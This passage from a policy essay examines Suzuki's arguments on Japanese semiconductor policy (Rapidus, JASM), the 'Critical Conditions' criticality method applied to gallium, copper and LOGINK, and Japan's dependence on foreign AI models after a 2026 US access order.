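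James (2026) reports in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* that in July 2026 Rapidus had about 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying in volume. In October it announced 17 partners that will help customers design chips, which is useful but doesn't provide the orders needed to fill a factory. Customers want to see good yields before they commit, and a factory improves its yields partly by making a lot of chips. Negrine and colleagues therefore think Rapidus needs a big customer, such as Nvidia or Qualcomm, that is willing to help it learn.

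Suzuki conceded that funding was a serious risk. When he wrote, the eight founders had invested only ¥7.3 billion, against ¥920 billion in subsidies, and he wanted parliament to pass a bill guaranteeing private investment. The state has since bought shares itself. By June 2026 it had provided ¥2.6 trillion in all, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026).

Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) reports that share capital from all investors had reached ¥425 billion. About ¥2.35 trillion of the state's money is research support. If the rest of the state's money went into shares, private investors have put in roughly ¥180 billion, about 25 times Suzuki's figure but only 7% of what the state has paid. Mass production is supposed to cost about ¥5 trillion, so Rapidus has raised a little over half of what it needs.

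### Indispensable, or only less dependent?

Suzuki links JASM to strategic autonomy and Rapidus to strategic indispensability, which requires making something others cannot replace. Rapidus does not seem to meet that requirement even if everything goes well. TSMC and Samsung already make 2-nanometre chips and Intel also competes, so customers could replace Rapidus more easily than they could replace TSMC.

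Another supplier would still be valuable. The analyst Akira Minamikawa told Okasaka and Nussey that about a fifth of the market is open to TSMC's rivals, and that many of these customers cannot get capacity at TSMC because their orders are too small. If a war stopped production in Taiwan, any working plant elsewhere would matter a great deal. Another supplier would make Japan and its friends less dependent on Taiwan, but it would give Japan little to threaten anyone with.

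Rapidus itself relies on IBM's technology and needs lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which the economist Jun Akabane counts among its difficulties in APARC's *A Tale of Two Approaches to Revitalize Japan's Semiconductor Industry*. The US government could also restrict whom Rapidus sells to, since American export rules cover many foreign-made chips. Suzuki welcomes the foreign partners as proof that Japan has accepted an international division of labour. That is sensible industrial policy, but Japan gains less leverage from Rapidus if the company needs American permission to sell its chips.

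Japan has a better claim to being indispensable in equipment and materials, where Suzuki notes that it is still strong. Solís and Duchâtel report in *The renaissance of the Japanese semiconductor industry* that Japanese companies have 88% of the world market for the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and develop the pattern, 50% of the market for those chemicals and 53% for silicon wafers. The food company Ajinomoto makes an insulating film used in packaging AI chips. A ministry official said that Japan could not have attracted TSMC without Ibiden, which makes the base that such chips sit on.

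Japan had all of this leverage before Rapidus. A leading-edge factory at home could help preserve it by giving suppliers a nearby customer to develop new products with, and Minamikawa expects the suppliers to benefit. This indirect argument for Rapidus seems stronger than Suzuki's direct one, though it is hard to say whether it justifies ¥2.6 trillion. Using the leverage is also risky, as Japan learned when it restricted exports of materials to South Korea's chipmakers in 2019.

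### Can the plants pay their way?

Tagami, writing for the Institute of Geoeconomics in May 2026, is more doubtful than Suzuki about the economics. Rapidus plans to make small batches of many different chips and deliver them quickly. Advanced chips are very expensive to design, and a small batch spreads that cost over few chips. Suzuki does not address this problem in his essays, and his own account of TSMC's history suggests that profits come from scale.

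Tagami also points out that Japan has few products that use 2-nanometre chips. JASM did not have this problem, because TSMC had insisted on bringing in Sony, which needed chips for its image sensors. Suzuki relies on foreign demand and offers no answer to the weak demand at home. The new schedule may help a little, since chips for cars and robots now come first and Japan has large manufacturers of both. Tagami suggests looking for other niches that bigger foundries overlook, such as medical technology and space systems.

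Another weakness is that Japanese chipmakers often send wafers abroad to be cut into chips, tested and packaged. Nearly 60% of the world's capacity for this work is in China and Taiwan, according to Negrine and colleagues. A war over Taiwan could therefore leave Japan with plenty of wafers and few usable chips. Suzuki mentions TSMC's research in Japan on stacking chips but does not discuss this dependence.

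Companies have begun to close the gap. *Rapidus expands Hokkaido chip hub with packaging and analysis* (Wang, 2026) reports that Rapidus is adding advanced packaging near its factory. *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC is also expanding advanced packaging in Japan.

Suzuki concedes that Japan is short of engineers. Rapidus has sent more than 100 engineers to IBM's laboratory in New York State and has an agreement with Hokkaido University, but he doubts that Japan can train enough people before mass production begins. He adds that Taiwan and the United States have the same problem. Japan's shortage is partly a result of the decline he describes, because many experienced engineers left for Taiwan, South Korea and China. TSMC runs an engineering site in Tsukuba whose staff reportedly include many veterans of the old Japanese industry.

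Japan's earlier industrial policy had mixed results. A joint research programme of the late 1970s received about $150 million in public money and helped Japan take the lead in memory chips, though historians dispute how much. Later the government backed a project in Tsukuba on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique now used to print the most advanced chips. Canon and Nikon, which were supposed to build the machines, eventually gave up, but the project helped Japanese makers of masks, chemicals and wafers, which still supply the whole world. Rapidus could also help suppliers even if it fails, but that would be an expensive way to support them.

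The returns from Kumamoto are easier to see, but they are unevenly spread. Wang (2026) reports in *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* that chip output has risen by 60% on Kyushu, the island where JASM is, but local companies have won only a limited share of the spending. A regional financial group estimated JASM's wider economic effect at $51 billion over ten years, using some figures from the companies involved. Negrine and colleagues found no independent cost-benefit study of Rapidus.

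In 2021 Suzuki had asked for that kind of calculation to be done before the government paid to protect an industry. In 2025 he called for continued support and urged the cabinet to show as much passion as its predecessor, but he did not say when Japan should stop paying. One government official told Okasaka and Nussey more bluntly that nobody will know for ten years whether Rapidus has succeeded, and that by then "no one will be able to take responsibility".

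## How would he decide which technologies to protect, AI among them?

Suzuki has wondered for years how much a country should pay for economic security, and he raised the question again in 2023 lecture slides without answering it. He has since helped write a method for making such choices. *Critical Conditions* (Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki, 2026) sets out four levels of questions for judging criticality, meaning how much a rival's control of a resource, product or technology would endanger national security compared with other cases.

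Hugo Bromley is a historian of manufacturing and trade at Cambridge, and Eyck Freymann is a fellow of Stanford's Hoover Institution, which published the paper in May 2026. The Japanese version followed in September, with added explanation by Suzuki. Suzuki sits on the Japanese government's Growth Strategy Council, so he has some chance of getting officials to use the method.

### Too many critical technologies

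Governments and think tanks call so many things critical, from AI to marine batteries, that the word no longer helps anyone choose among them. In the paper's words, "If everything is critical, nothing is." Analysts usually look for chokepoints, steps in a supply chain held by so few suppliers that whoever controls them can stop the rest. But a list of chokepoints does not show which ones matter most, how likely a rival is to use them, or which remedy is cheapest.

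A government that does too little about a dependency becomes more dependent and pays more to fix the problem later, while doing too much wastes money, distorts markets and may annoy the allies it needs. The paper therefore recommends that officials presume a dependency is of low or medium criticality until the evidence shows otherwise.

Much of the advice officials receive is biased. A company that wants a subsidy has reason to exaggerate how critical its product is, while a foreign supplier that wants to keep its customers has reason to play down the danger. The paper proposes having economists, industry experts and security officials work through the same questions. This should help, but companies still hold much of the information, such as who supplies whom and at what profit. In slides from March 2025, Suzuki himself listed supply-chain companies among the bodies government analysts would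 need to work with.

Officials also fear blame. If a project fails, critics may call it waste or favouritism, so officials tend to act where they have political cover, which may not be where the danger is greatest. With a shared method, they could show that they had asked the agreed questions and used the best information available. They could also use the method to avoid responsibility for their decisions, although the authors insist that they want to make officials more accountable.

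### The four levels, applied to gallium

The paper's appendix works through three cases. One is gallium, a metal used in chips for military radar, 5G networks and electric car chargers.

At the first level, analysts map where a good comes from and who uses it. They look at who owns the producers and which patents, tools and raw materials production requires. They also look at civilian use, because a government can draw on civilian stocks in an emergency. China produces 95 to 98% of the world's primary gallium, as a by-product of refining aluminium, and about 90% of the special resin used to extract it. Nothing can replace gallium in the radars in the near term, and the paper rates the danger high.

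The second level is direct dependence on a state that has the ability and the motive to exploit its position. A state with a monopoly can cut off supply, or flood the market to ruin competitors. A state with a technological lead can choose who gets the technology, and can collect data from foreigners who have no alternative. Analysts also consider how much a state would lose by applying such pressure. China loses almost nothing by restricting gallium, which is a minor by-product. China began requiring export licences for it in August 2023 and banned exports to the United States in December 2024. The authors again rate the danger high.

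Indirect dependence, the third level, arises when a supplier is friendly but weak or exposed. A rival might claim its territory, blockade its ports or cut its undersea cables. These risks fit Taiwan closely, though the paper does not work through the case of advanced chips. The danger is low for gallium because the countries best placed to produce more are stable democracies such as Japan, Australia and Canada, though they still need the Chinese resin.

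At the fourth level, analysts judge how quickly buyers could adapt. If a rival has already tried to exploit the dependency, the authors treat the result as better evidence than any forecast. In gallium's case, international prices rose by 150% or more, but there is no public sign that the restrictions stopped any defence production. Some gallium arrived through third countries, and companies had stocks. But producers outside China have costs 30 to 50% higher, and new Western plants are years away. The authors rate the capacity to adapt as medium, and gallium's overall criticality as medium but rising.

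They recommend a stockpile, extraction plants in allied countries and research into the resin, which together would cost $280 million to $650 million, a small sum by the standards of chip policy. Mining.com's *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US* cites a US Geological Survey estimate that a ban on gallium and germanium could cost the American economy $3.4 billion. Even at $650 million, the plan would pay for itself if it had about a one-in-five chance of preventing such a loss, although the estimate covers two metals and the plan only one. They do not make this comparison, but officials would need something like it to decide whether gallium should come before another project.

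The paper also lists events that should move gallium up to high. One was China's suspension of its export ban expiring in November 2026 without renewal. China renewed the suspension, but only for two months, so this condition has not been met. A separate ban on sales to American military users remained in place, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The renewal therefore does not help military buyers, although gallium is critical mainly because of its use in military radar. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* also notes that when China first suspended the wider ban, it did not mention the licences it had required since 2023.

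### How the levels add up

The other two cases are copper and LOGINK, a free platform that China's transport ministry runs for managing ports and cargo. LOGINK has agreements with at least 24 foreign ports.

| | Gallium | LOGINK | Copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger from where production and use take place | High | Medium to high | Low |
| Danger from direct dependence | High | High | Low to medium |
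| Danger from indirect dependence | Low | High | Low to medium |
| Capacity to adapt | Medium | Low to medium | High |
| Overall criticality | Medium, rising | High | Low |

Copper is one case that can wait. Although China refines about half of the world's supply, many countries mine copper, China has to import the concentrate it refines, and the United States gets about nine-tenths of its refined imports from Chile, Canada and Mexico. The authors advise against a stockpile and against paying for new smelters in Chile, which would cost $1 billion to $3 billion each.

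LOGINK ranks highest, although China has never used it for coercion. The authors worry that its data would make other kinds of pressure more effective. For instance, China might learn which countries gallium still passes through to reach American buyers during a ban. They think such dependencies deserve priority because reducing one weakens several threats at once.

That may be right, but the paper has no rule for how much it should count. It gives no weights for combining the levels and, by its own description, contains no data or theory. Gallium and LOGINK each have two high ratings for danger, and China has restricted gallium, yet gallium ranks lower. The main reason seems to be that buyers coped. This is sensible, but a threat that nobody has carried out produces no evidence that buyers can cope, so it may look worse than one that somebody has carried out.

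Another team could reasonably rate LOGINK medium. The authors intend a qualitative judgement, and numerical scores might only hide the guesswork. But they also hope the method will reduce disagreement among allies, who could agree on every question and still disagree about the order. It would help to rate some old dependencies using only what officials knew at the time, then compare the ratings with what happened.

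The paper also proposes using AI to apply the questions to tens of thousands of products and proposals. Analysts would then concentrate on those the AI marks as high or uncertain. The AI's worst mistakes would probably be marking dangerous products as low, since analysts would have little reason to look at them again.

### Rare earths and the cost of self-sufficiency

The paper's main historical example is China's restriction of rare earth exports to Japan in 2010. According to the paper, Japanese companies and agencies built other supply chains and developed substitutes within several years, so China's pressure reduced its own leverage.

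Armstrong's import figures show a less lasting success, since China's share of Japan's supply later rose again. *Critical Conditions* is inconsistent about the lesson, as its gallium section cites rare earths as a warning that alternative suppliers can collapse once the dominant country lifts its restrictions.

Japan adapted fast enough to get through the crisis, but many buyers then went back to the cheapest source, so someone has to pay for the alternative in years without a crisis. The authors tell analysts to look into this but are unsure of the answer themselves. For gallium, they describe a common minimum price as "not essential" in their table of options, yet their recommended plan relies on one to protect new producers from Chinese dumping.

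The authors think it is almost always a mistake for a country to avoid the problem by making everything at home. Trade barriers invite retaliation, and protected industries tend to need permanent subsidies and charge more for worse products. Worries about cheap Chinese steel led the United States to restrict steel from Canada.

They argue that encouraging production to move out of one country into the rest of the world distorts markets much less than forcing it into a single country. The rest of the world includes neutral countries, which account for about a third of global output. For this reason they are wary even of "friend-shoring", or moving supply chains to allies.

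The paper allows exceptions to its argument against self-sufficiency where neutral countries cannot enforce export controls, and where the United States needs to control production of a strategic technology to keep its lead. The second exception could be very large, and the paper does not say which technologies qualify. Advanced chips and AI are obvious candidates, so the argument may offer the least guidance on the technologies where Japan is spending most heavily.

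### What Suzuki says about AI

*Critical Conditions* mentions AI only as a technology that people call critical and as a tool for analysts. In his 2026 interview with World Geostrategic Insights, Suzuki describes the United States and China as overwhelmingly dominant in AI and says Japan is developing its own so that neither can dominate it. He is arguing for autonomy and does not claim that AI will make Japan indispensable.

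The interviewer also asked which emerging technologies would be most critical to international relations. Suzuki replied that it was unclear whether any of them would be. He expects AI to affect armies and economies a great deal. But he also expects it to spread to many countries, as the internet did, so having it may not give any particular country political power.

His remarks on quantum computing are harder to reconcile. He first says that research should give Japan "a sort of strategic indispensability", since the technology is not yet in practical use. In his next answer he predicts that quantum computing will become universal too, and says Japan does research to avoid being left behind. Japan cannot be indispensable for a technology that everyone has, though it might make a component that others cannot replace, as it does in chipmaking. He does not make that argument.

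The comparison with the internet also fits badly with *Critical Conditions*, which warns that a technological leader can draw other countries into its networks and keep them there. Suzuki explains the chip controls by the American belief that a lead in AI brings military superiority, and the comparison does not fit easily with that belief either. He may think the Americans are wrong, or that power comes from the chips, which few companies can make, while knowledge of how to build the models spreads.

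His colleagues take AI more seriously as a source of power. 塩野, 齊藤 et al. (2025) argue in *生成AIの開発競争をめぐる地経学*, a report for his institute, that AI becomes national power only when combined with money, talent, computing and institutions. These are much harder to copy than an algorithm. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that US private investment in AI approached $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's reported figure. The estimate leaves out public money, but it suggests that AI may spread much less evenly than the internet did.

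### When an ally cuts off access

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic then cut off all customers (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (田邉 and 新田, *Fable 5 の提供再開が示す AI 規制の限界*, 2026).

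The order showed that one government could deny the rest of the world a leading AI model. This counts against Suzuki's view that AI may give its owners little political power, although 18 days is a short time and the dispute concerned the models' hacking ability. In his March 2025 slides he had advised Japan to choose trustworthy partners where it could not avoid dependence, but this order came from the United States, Japan's closest ally.

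Suzuki has not put AI models through the four levels. A rough attempt from Japan's side would start with the small number of mostly American companies that make the leading models. At the second level, the American government can clearly cut off access, but its motive is less certain because a long ban would also hurt American companies. 田邉 and 新田 suggest that this may have helped end the June order, since Chinese models were catching up quickly. Japan's indirect dependence on Taiwan also matters, because the models run on chips from there.

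Japan's capacity to adapt is the hardest part to judge. On 22 June the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched Fugu, a system that divides a task among models from several providers. In *Sovereign AI After Fugu*, a commentary for Suzuki's institute, Capistrano (2026) argues that such systems can switch to another model when one becomes unavailable, so countries like Japan could keep their access to advanced AI without building everything themselves. He admits that these countries would still depend on other people's models and computing power, and that Fugu's performance needs independent testing.

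On this evidence, a medium rating seems fair. It would rise to high if essential services in Japan came to rely on one American model. Capistrano's approach also fits the case against self-sufficiency in *Critical Conditions* better than a plan for a wholly Japanese AI would.

A Japanese official who followed the paper's questions literally might not count dependence on the United States as a risk. The paper judges how critical a technology is to the United States, a focus Suzuki keeps in the Japanese version, and its second level concerns adversaries. Analysts begin by asking whether relations with a supplier are good and whether its system of government is hostile. By those tests, the United States poses no danger to Japan. The paper does say that its method works for any country, and its definition of direct dependence would cover an ally, but Japan would have to rewrite the questions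 to include allies.

### Dangers without a rival

Suzuki does not discuss loss of control over AI systems, the safety of models or international rules for AI in the interview, in *Critical Conditions*, or in his essays on chips. He studies pressure between states, so the omission is understandable, but it limits how far his work can guide AI governance. The four levels help analysts work out what a hostile country might do with a technology, but they do not cover harm that an AI system could cause by accident or in the hands of criminals, whoever owns it. In June the American government was worried about an American company's models. Analysts using the four levels would have missed that danger, because the United States did not depend on a rival for those models.

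Parts of the method could still be useful for AI safety, though this is an inference from his work, not his proposal. A government that wants to restrict a dangerous model needs to know who else could supply the same capability and how quickly users would switch. Analysts collect this information at the method's first and fourth levels. It mattered in June, when one of Anthropic's grounds for restoring access was that other models had the same hacking abilities as Fable 5.

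Suzuki's prediction that AI will spread like the internet also has a consequence he does not discuss. If he is right, one country's export controls can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities but not prevent it, and safety will depend more on rules that many governments accept.
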